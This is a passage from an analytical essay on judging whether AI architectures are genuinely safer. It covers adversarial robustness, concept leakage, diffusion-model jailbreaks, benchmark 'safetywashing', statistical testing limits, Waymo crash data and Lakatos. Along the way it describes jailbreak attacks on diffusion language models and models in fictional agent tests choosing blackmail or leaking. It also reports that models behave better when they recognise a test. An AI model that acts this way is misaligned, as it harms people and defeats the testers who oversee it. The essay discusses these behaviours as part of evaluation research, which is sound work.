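The first row is more complicated. Both networks had trained on attacked images, and without that training both scored zero against attacks of this strength. Bai and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing the convolutional network's activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. They describe this as borrowing from the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network's computation, so it belongs to the architecture. The architecture did matter here, but because of the activation function rather than the self-attention that people had credited.

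The transformer outperformed the convolutional network on difficult natural photographs under every change of training. When Bai and colleagues trained a convolutional network to imitate the transformer, it still got only 5.2% right. A transformer that learned from a convolutional network scoring 4.5% reached 10.9%. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from the design, but the advantage is modest, since the transformer still got seven of every eight photographs wrong.

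The study also shows that identical training can be unfair to one design. Using the convolutional network's recipe to train the transformer against attacks lowered its score by more than eight points, to 31.9%. The transformer's optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, made the convolutional network's training collapse. A fairer rule is to give both designs the same data and computing budget and let supporters of each choose the best training they can find within those limits.

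### Spiking networks

The neurons in a spiking neural network fire a pulse only when their charge crosses a threshold, roughly as brain cells do. The title of one early paper, *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020), describes robustness as inherent to these networks, and its subtitle names two design features, discrete input encoding and non-linear activations.

Later that year, *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters* (2020) objected that such claims ignored how much spiking networks differ from one another. Engineers must choose the voltage at which neurons fire and how long the network runs, and the paper investigates how both choices affect robustness. "Spiking" therefore describes a family of architectures, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

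A comparison of two spiking networks supports the objection. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that SEW-ResNet, with no added defense, resisted attacks about as well as several of the best purpose-built defenses, but Spiking-ResNet did not. Spiking alone therefore can't explain SEW-ResNet's resistance.

The paper attributes the robustness to the network's gradients, which an attacker uses to estimate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In SEW-ResNet most of these values are zero, so they give the attacker less information. This could be real protection, or the gradients could just be a poor guide to a weakness that a different attack would find, as has happened with many other defenses. The researchers checked the size of the gradients to rule this out. They also found a trade-off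 between robustness and accuracy, so a spiking network that resists attack may be less accurate on ordinary images.

Other researchers now treat spiking networks as needing help to become robust. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) traces much of the vulnerability to neurons whose charge is close to the firing threshold. *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* (Ding, Pan and colleagues, 2024) says these networks are still not robust enough to protect safety-critical applications such as self-driving cars, and proposes changes to both the neurons and the training. This evidence may justify giving particular spiking designs some credit for resisting particular attacks, but it does not support the original general claim.

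### When the mechanism is missing

A system can also perform well while the mechanism meant to make it trustworthy does very little. Concept bottleneck models are meant to reach their answers through concepts that people can read. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes these models as having two parts. The first turns an input x into a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and the second predicts the answer from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). A doctor might see that such a model diagnosed arthritis because it scored "narrowed joint" at 0.9, and could correct the score if the joint looked normal.

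The second part of the model never receives the X-ray. But the scores it receives are usually decimals, and a decimal can carry more than one piece of information. Training may lead the first part to give 0.91 to some patients and 0.93 to others, and so pass on facts unrelated to the joint, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose a model has to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and its only concepts are "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". Both concepts are false for the other eight digits, so a model that used only the concepts would have to guess on those and would be right at most 60% of the time on average. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a similar odd-or-even example and shows that leakage can let a model reach high accuracy even when its concepts are uninformative.

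*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal test. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it and Y is the correct answer, the score leaks when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, the score reveals more about the answer than the concept itself could. The paper also points out that a model can predict its concepts accurately and still not have an effective bottleneck.

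Even a direct measure of leakage can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the following leakage figures for four concept-based designs, each from a single training run. Zero would mean that the scores contain no extra information about the answer.

| Design | Leakage about the answer |
|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.098 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 |
| ECBM | 0.002 |

ECBM looks almost perfect on leakage, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. An inspector would be more likely to notice this by changing a concept by hand and checking whether the answer changed.

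One remedy is to round every score to yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc bottleneck. It also reports that concept embedding models (CEM in the table), which researchers introduced to improve accuracy, tend to make leakage worse.

Leakage does no harm if a hospital only wants accurate diagnoses, but it matters if the hospital stops checking them because doctors can supposedly read the model's reasons. The form that the split office assistant's reader model passes to its planner is a similar weak point. A field that accepts only a date can carry little else, but a free-text field could pass the planner an entire instruction from an outsider's message, which the split is meant to prevent.

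### Diffusion language models

Most chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over multiple steps, in almost any order. Researchers have begun to ask whether this difference in architecture makes a model safer.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, argue that diffusion gives "intrinsic robustness" against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into a harmful answer. One attack that works about half the time on Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model, worked only 16% of the time on LLaDA-1.5, a diffusion model. Signs of compliance often appeared in the early steps and gave way to a refusal later. He and colleagues explain this by assuming that each step multiplies the probability of an unsafe text by some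 factor below one. If the factor were always 0.9, 50 steps would cut the probability to about half a percent of its starting value.

The same paper reports an attack for which the assumption fails. The estimated probability of an unsafe text stayed high throughout, and the attack succeeded 63% of the time on LLaDA. He and colleagues then used a related approach to jailbreak Google's Gemini Diffusion. "Intrinsic" is therefore too strong for what they found. The comparison with Llama also fills only two of the four cells in the robot table, because the two models have different developers and training. The lower success rate might be due to diffusion, to LLaDA's safety training, or to the attack's design, which was meant for autoregressive models.

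*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) provides a more closely matched comparison. It measures hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, in the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B and in Dream-7B, a diffusion model whose developers started from Qwen's weights. On short factual questions, Dream had a hallucination rate of 92.5% and Qwen 89.1%, a gap of about three points. The gap was about nine points in a looser pairing of similar-sized models trained separately, where the diffusion model LLaDA-8B had a rate of 95.1% and Llama-3-8B had 85.9%. Two pairs are too few to be sure, but some of the larger gap probably has nothing to do with diffusion. Guo and Tan acknowledge that even the closer match is imperfect, because converting Qwen into Dream took further training, which changes what a model knows.

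They also write that current diffusion models cannot correct a token once they have filled it in. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' account, in which later steps correct unsafe fragments. Both may be right if the fragments were provisional guesses for places that were still blank, but someone should check this before relying on self-correction as a safety mechanism.

Diffusion models do better on privacy than autoregressive models. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) prompted both kinds of model with the opening words of passages from their training data. The diffusion models reproduced much less of the personal information that followed, such as email addresses. The paper also proves, under an assumption that its experiments support, that a diffusion model is more likely to reproduce training text verbatim when it generates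 in more steps. Autoregressive generation is the extreme case, with one token per step.

The privacy advantage therefore depends partly on a setting that an operator can change. Guo and Tan found that Dream's long factual answers improved with more steps, so an operator who adds steps to get better answers may lose some privacy. A safety claim for the design would have to include the number of steps among the conditions under which it holds.

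*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a baseline comparison between one model of each kind, trained on the same data with the same computing budget and hardware. It doesn't test safety, but safety researchers could compare the architectures more cleanly by giving two such models identical safety training and then attacking both. For now, diffusion looks better than autoregressive generation for some hazards and worse for others.

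### Safetywashing

General capability is harder to match between systems than data, because a better design often produces a more capable system. More capable systems also score higher on many safety tests, so a higher score may not show that the design itself is safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress.

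The researchers combined the results of 12 capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one score per model. The score is the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the results that captures the most variation among the models. For 26 chat models, it captured 71% of the variation. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from −100% (reverse order) through zero (no relation) to 100% (same order). On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

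| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

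Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability. A new architecture that does well on TruthfulQA may therefore just be better at learning, and a larger model of the old design might have done equally well. Users benefit from fewer misconceptions whatever the cause, but the improvement is not a reason to credit the architecture with safety.

The result can depend on the choice of measure. Two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy on the same test. The first, the Brier score, also rewards accuracy itself. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. They add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since one that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

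Later studies mostly support the warning, with some complications. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior agreed more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. The scoring method, such as grading by another language model, was also a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than their stated subject was. A new design could therefore score well on several safety tests because it suits one style of grading.

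In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. They found that a single "safety" ability explained only 47% of the differences among models, while three separate abilities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A design can therefore score higher on a refusal benchmark by refusing more requests of every kind, so its designers should report how often it refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

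For AI agents, the evidence is less settled. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety across 21 models. Adding newer models, for a total of 40, weakened the correlation to −0.16. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models but disappeared among 18. Someone who tests a new architecture on only a handful of models could easily find such a pattern by chance.

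Wang and colleagues also describe how a weak system can look safe. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, scores an agent by how much of each task it completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Testers can avoid this by recording refusals, failed attempts and completed harms separately. If a new design completes fewer harmful tasks than the old one but attempts just as many, its advantage will probably disappear when its agents become more competent.

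## How much testing, and by whom, is enough?

Suppose a new design does better than an old one in a fair comparison, and its agents cause no harm in 1,000 test tasks. The design may still fail once in every 2,000 tasks, because a failure that rare would probably not show up in 1,000. But it is easy to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of tasks completed without harm.

### The rule of three

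If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n successes can ask how large p could be before such a clean run became surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. For the office assistant's 300 attack campaigns, the same rule gives a limit of 3/300, or one in 100.

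The 95% is not the chance that the system is safe enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free running needed | With 1,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours (four months) | 3 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million hours (340 years) | Four months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 340 years |

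If one trial fails, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and if two fail, it rises to about 6.3/n. The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they would notice only a share s, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). For example, if a language model grades an agent's work and misses half of the agent's harmful acts, the limit doubles.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries do set the standard in the bottom row of the table. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that a catastrophic failure in a commercial airplane must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all airplanes of that type, which works out at about one failure in a billion hours. This standard is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least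 one such failure in 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for ways around the impossible amount of testing and found none that worked. They first considered extrapolation, in which engineers fix each bug they find, measure the new failure rate and project the trend forward. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet an aircraft standard once engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take more than 300,000 years.

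Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. If each version is wrong on one input in a million and they fail independently, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that safety requires. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show that a model of joint failures is wrong, but never that it is right for software this reliable. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of several AI safeguards, assuming they are independent, faces the same problem.

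Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who knows nothing else about a program, and has watched it run for t hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. They would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on another billion. Finding and fixing faults also improves reliability less as testing continues, because the common faults turn up first. In one military-style command and control system, raising the average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 units of running time took nearly 12 times as much testing.

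For some systems, this much testing is feasible. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day, but can be tested ten times a second, would need only about 16 months of testing to reach the aircraft standard. AI developers can often do something similar by running many copies of an agent in simulation. Looking back after nearly two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having ever set one numerical limit for all systems, which they said would be "absurd".

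Engineers can also start with evidence other than test results. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers understand a system well enough to be 95% confident it has no critical faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. Engineers can also introduce the system gradually. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and the first year's record supports the second year's flights.

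An architecture with a mechanism that outsiders understand and have checked could supply the prior confidence that testing alone cannot. However, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems built by machine learning may not qualify, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough. An architect who wants the tenfold bonus would have to show that the part people understand prevents the harm.

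### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars are a useful test of this reasoning because we can now check it against miles actually driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to answer three questions with 95% confidence. The human rates are for the United States in 2013.

| What the cars must show | Deaths (humans: 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (humans: 77 per 100 million miles) |
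|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first row applies the rule of three. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

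Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in the first cell of the table. It drove most of those miles after opening the service to the public, so it could not have used this evidence to decide whether to open the service.

The record is very strong on injuries. By Waymo's figures, average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone, and Waymo had about 180. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the numbers are about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. These differences are too large to be luck. The record is much weaker on deaths alone, which Waymo's headline figures combine with serious injuries. Even 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died, and one death would raise the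 requirement to about 435 million. The human rate in the table also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, made its own comparison by analyzing 736 crash reports submitted to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) puts the reduction in crashes with injuries at 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%.

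The results vary by city. Axios reports that IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. These differences may explain the gap, but they also mean that anyone deciding about one city should not rely on the overall average.

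All these calculations assume that future use will resemble past use, and that assumption is usually less reliable than the arithmetic. Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that its cars drive only on urban roads that it has already mapped. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the vehicles it examined. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so a strict tester would restart the count after every update. Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough in a separate safety case before each release, and doesn't treat the record as proof.

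So the record justifies a good deal of trust in this service in these places. It justifies much less credit for an architecture, because it covers the whole operation, including the maps and sensors, and doesn't show which part prevents the crashes.

### Opponents who adapt

Attackers search for the one situation in which an AI system will fail, which other drivers seldom do to a robotaxi. If a system misbehaves on one input in a billion, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. The number of trials without a failure is therefore a poor guide to security unless the trials are serious attempts to break the system.

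Researchers have learned this repeatedly from defenses against doctored images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defenses from a single conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on an effect that made attacks fail without making the network much harder to fool.

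The effect concerned the gradients that guide an attack. If a defense rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, for example, most tiny changes to an image make no difference to the output, so the gradients are zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. But images that fool the network still exist. The three researchers ran images through such steps as usual, then calculated the gradients as if the steps were smooth. Where a defense added randomness, they averaged the gradients over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly.

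They also listed signs that a test is unreliable because its attack is weak. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a different one, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Random guessing beating a careful search is another sign. Anyone who claims that a spiking network's sparse gradients make it robust should run these checks first.

Designers then began to test their own defenses with attacks tailored to them, known as adaptive attacks. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen more defenses from leading conferences, although most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks. They had chosen the thirteen for their teaching value, so the result doesn't estimate how many defenses fail in general, but it does show that sincere effort by designers is not enough. No single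 attack worked on all thirteen, so a tester can't just run a standard program and report the score. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reached a similar result for language-model defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### What survived

Two approaches have held up much better. In adversarial training, developers search for the most damaging small change to each training image and teach the network to classify the changed image correctly. They choose the weights that minimize the average of

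max error(image + δ), over every change δ up to a set size.

Training a network on attacked images makes it less sensitive to the attackers' changes instead of hiding its gradients. In the 2018 re-test, the best network trained this way correctly classified 47% of attacked images from a standard set of small pictures. Later attacks lowered that figure by only a few points. However, the protection is modest, comes from training rather than from the architecture, and is reliable only for the kinds and sizes of change that the developers trained against.

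Randomized smoothing comes with a proof. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take a vote. A small change to the original barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote much. If the noise has strength σ and the winning answer gets at least a share p of the vote, the answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

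R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the bell curve. With σ at 0.5 and p at 90%, R is about 0.64. Since the program estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, each guarantee carries a small, stated chance of error. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the researchers could guarantee correct answers for 49% of images against changes of up to 0.5. Spread evenly over a photograph, a change that size would be invisible.

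Smoothing is one of the better examples of intrinsic safety in AI. The theorem holds whatever weights training produces, and it specifies a mechanism, a hazard and a precise envelope. But the hazard is narrow. The proof guarantees only that an answer won't change, not that it is correct, and a sticker on a road sign would be far outside the envelope. Training still determines how large p is, and so how much protection a user gets.

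### When the model knows it is being tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators could have repeated the official test any number of times without detecting the excess. Researchers at West Virginia University, with money from a nonprofit, found it by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

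An AI model could do the same without anyone having programmed it to. Researchers reported in 2026 that leading models can often distinguish a test from real use, and that some behave better when they identify a situation as a test. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of them. After 3,000 passes, only about 30 of them are evidence about real use, so by the formula for failures that testers overlook, the limit on the failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Nobody knows what share of tests a model recognizes. If it recognizes all of them, the passes set no limit on its failure rate in real use.

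Testers can build tests from real tasks, and they can keep measuring after release, as the researchers in West Virginia did. For claims about architecture, they can also deliberately train copies to cause the harm whenever they get a chance, as the office assistant's makers agreed to do. If a copy trained to leak the code can't do so because no path exists, it matters much less whether the other copies detect that someone is watching than it would for a claim that rests on a model's good intentions.

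### Who should do the testing

Designers know their system best and can test it early and cheaply. But they are poor judges of when they have tested enough, because a failed attack is good news for them and they have little reason to suspect that they attacked badly. A reader who trusted the designers' own tests in 2018 would have been misled about at least seven of the nine defenses.

Rivals have the opposite incentive, since breaking a well-known defense builds a researcher's reputation. But they choose their own targets, so a defense may be unbroken only because nobody has attacked it. Carlini worked on all three of the re-tests described above, which suggests that few people do this work. Rivals can also test unfairly, for example by announcing a "break" that needed a larger change than the designers had claimed to resist. A written envelope and a neutral referee would settle most such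 disputes.

Funded outsiders can test a whole list of claims, including the dull ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that other safety-critical industries decide how independent the checkers must be based on how critical the system is. They found that AI safety frameworks relied on weak methods such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behavior, and then on adjusting the same model, which "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". Paid outsiders aren't independent if the developer picks them, limits their access and can drop them after a bad result. It would be better for a third party to choose the team and pay it a fixed fee, with a bonus for every confirmed failure.

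Independent data matter as well as independent people. IIHS could check Waymo's claims because federal rules require companies to report their crashes. But both analyses depend on reports that Waymo filed, and Waymo's website quotes the institute's research chief under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". Their totals agree, which is reassuring, but agreement between two wholly separate sources would be more reassuring.

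For a design that has to resist attack, it seems sensible to use all three groups in turn. The designers should fix the flaws they can find, then publish the code, and then have paid attackers who have seen it try to break the design. The design should be credited with safety only after this last step.

### How hard they have to look

"No failure found" means little unless the testers say how hard they looked. A useful report would state how many people attacked the system, how long they had, what they knew about it, how much computing power they used, and when each successful attack occurred. If attackers were still finding new weaknesses in the final week, they stopped too early.

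The best evidence that attackers have searched a system well is that they find flaws known to be there. Engineers can secretly plant ten weaknesses of varying difficulty in copies of the system. If the attackers find nine of them and nothing else, the design has passed a demanding test. If they find only two, their failure to find anything else is almost no evidence that the design is safe. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so somebody other than the designers should choose them.

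Testing effort should also match the effort real attackers would make. A week's work by two graduate students may be enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it is much too little for one that guards bank transfers, because a thief could profitably spend a year attacking it. Even a very good search shows only that attackers with particular skills and a particular budget did not get in. Cheaper AI labor makes such claims go out of date faster, because attackers may soon be able to buy a year's work for what a week's work costs now.

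### A critic who is never satisfied

Someone who distrusts a design can always ask for it to be tested against one more attack, so a developer may reasonably wonder why it should pay for any tests at all.

The critic is right that clean tests never prove a design safe, but unlimited testing would be unfair even to a system that meets its makers' claim. Suppose the office assistant leaks in one campaign in 1,000, a tenth of the rate its makers claim. A critic who may keep going for 3,000 campaigns has a 95% chance of finding at least one leak. But if the makers may stop whenever they like, they can quit while the record is clean. The two sides can avoid both problems by agreeing on a stopping rule before the test.

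Under the registered plan of 300 campaigns with no successes allowed, an assistant that leaks once in 1,000 campaigns would pass only 74% of the time. A plan with 630 campaigns and up to two successes allowed would pass that assistant 97% of the time, while being just as strict with one that leaks once in 100. The extra 330 campaigns make the test fairer to good designs, so it is reasonable for the developer to pay for them.

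A critic who rejects every possible rule, like an architect who counts no possible result as a failure, will not let evidence decide. Most critics will probably have narrower demands, such as better attackers or a more realistic setting, and the plan can include those. The agreement should also list what would reopen the question, such as a new kind of attack, a software update or a more capable model. After the test ends, critics can keep attacking the system at their own expense, and the makers must account for any leak they find.

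## How does a line of research on safe architectures earn or lose trust over time?

When attackers find a leak in the office assistant, its makers will probably repair the design, explain what went wrong and register another test. After a few years they may have published ten versions. A buyer who looks only at the latest result cannot tell whether the makers are solving the problem or explaining away one leak after another. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued for judging the whole series of versions, not just one.

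### What Lakatos proposed

Lakatos called such a series a research programme. Its supporters protect a *hard core*, a few central claims they have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, the supporters revise the *protective belt*, the auxiliary assumptions they need to derive predictions from the core, such as how many planets there are or how much the air bends starlight. In LeCun's objective-driven AI, the core might be that permanent guardrail costs stop a planning machine from doing harm. The belt would include the accuracy of the world model and the weight given to each cost.

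Popper distrusted people who rescue a theory from refutation. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, replied that good scientists routinely do this, because every theory faces contrary facts from the start. When Newton published his theory, astronomers already knew that it could not properly explain the moon's motion.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, calls a revision to a theory progressive if it predicts something that earlier versions and rival theories did not, and observers then confirm at least some of these predictions. A revision is degenerating if it predicts nothing new or if its new predictions keep failing. Every revision has to add to the theory's claims about the world, but confirmation can be delayed and needs to come only "intermittently".

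Suppose the hospital delivery robot keeps hitting wheelchairs. Its maker suggests that the world model misjudges anything on wheels because its training video showed only people walking. If so, the robot should also hit food trolleys, a prediction nobody has tested, and training it on video of wheelchairs should reduce both kinds of collision. If tests confirm both predictions, the revision is progressive.

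Lakatos, in *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, also distinguished three kinds of poor revision, which he called ad hoc. The robot's maker could commit any of them:

- The maker announces that wheelchair users do not count as pedestrians. This predicts nothing new.
- The maker blames wet floors. This does predict something new, that the robot will stop hitting wheelchairs on dry floors, but tests on dry floors find just as many collisions.
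- The maker adds a special rule for wheelchairs, and it works. But the rule has nothing to do with the programme's central idea, that a good general model of movement prevents collisions.

The special rule is the hardest of these to judge because it does make the robot safer, and a hospital should want it. But it is no reason to trust the architecture, since the next unfamiliar object may need its own special rule.

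### Two missing planets

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be for its gravity to explain the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin and found Neptune on the first night, within a degree of the predicted position.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit also deviated slightly from Newton's theory. The ellipse turns slowly around the sun, and it was turning faster than the theory predicted, by what astronomers later put at 43 seconds of arc per century, about a hundredth of a degree. He again proposed unseen matter, this time closer to the sun. An amateur astronomer said he had watched a small planet cross the sun's face. Le Verrier believed him, and the planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades. Two thought they had found it during the eclipse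 of 1878, but others saw nothing. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the 43 seconds without an extra planet.

Le Verrier defended Newton's theory of gravity in the same way both times, by proposing an unseen planet, and only observation showed that he was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan. Both proposals were respectable because he said where other people could look for the planets.

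The discovery of Neptune also made astronomers too willing to believe in Vulcan. A programme's past successes are a good reason to take its next explanation seriously, but they are not evidence that the explanation is true. If an architect correctly blamed a failure on a bad sensor last year and gives the same explanation for a new failure, somebody still has to examine the sensor.

### The weight of chlorine

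Some research programmes seem to have failed and then recover. In 1815 the English physician William Prout anonymously proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious exception. Prout knew there were many exceptions and blamed impure samples.

Lakatos describes how Prout's supporters invented better ways of purifying chemicals, but chlorine's measured weight stayed at 35.5. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had grown tired of the search, concluded that Prout's idea was without foundation. William Crookes rightly suggested in 1886 that some measured weights were only averages, but his proposed methods for separating the components failed. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school of physicists found that two atoms can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still have different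 weights. About three-quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest a weight close to 37, which averages out at 35.5.

This vindicated Prout only in part. The separate weights are close to whole numbers but not exactly equal to them, and heavier atoms are not simply clusters of hydrogen atoms. Lakatos nevertheless argues that there was never any reason to eliminate the programme. That is easier to say with hindsight. The measurements available in 1860 supported Stas, and the solution came as a by-product of research in another field rather than from Prout's followers.

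A research programme can be worth pursuing, and can even turn out to be largely right, without its original claims ever having been safe to rely on. Prout's supporters were entitled to keep looking, but a chemist who trusted them in 1860 and measured out chlorine as if its atomic weight were 35 would have used the wrong amount. That amount would still be wrong today, because ordinary chlorine averages 35.5.

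### What counts as a new prediction

At first Lakatos counted a prediction as new only if nobody knew the fact beforehand. Under that rule Einstein's theory got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the problem for more than half a century. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar thought this was absurd, and Lakatos accepted his amendment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a known fact can then count as new for a programme if no rival predicts it and the programme's core was not devised to explain it. Einstein had built his theory to solve other problems, and it explained Mercury's orbit without being designed to.

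The amendment is hard to apply because it seems to require knowing what a theorist was trying to do. John Worrall, another of Lakatos's colleagues in London, asked instead how the theory was built. In his account, a fact cannot support a theory's core if the theorist used that fact to fill in the details. If a theory leaves a number open and somebody sets it to match a measurement, the two will match whether or not the core is true. The measurement is then evidence only about which version of the theory to prefer, assuming the core is right.

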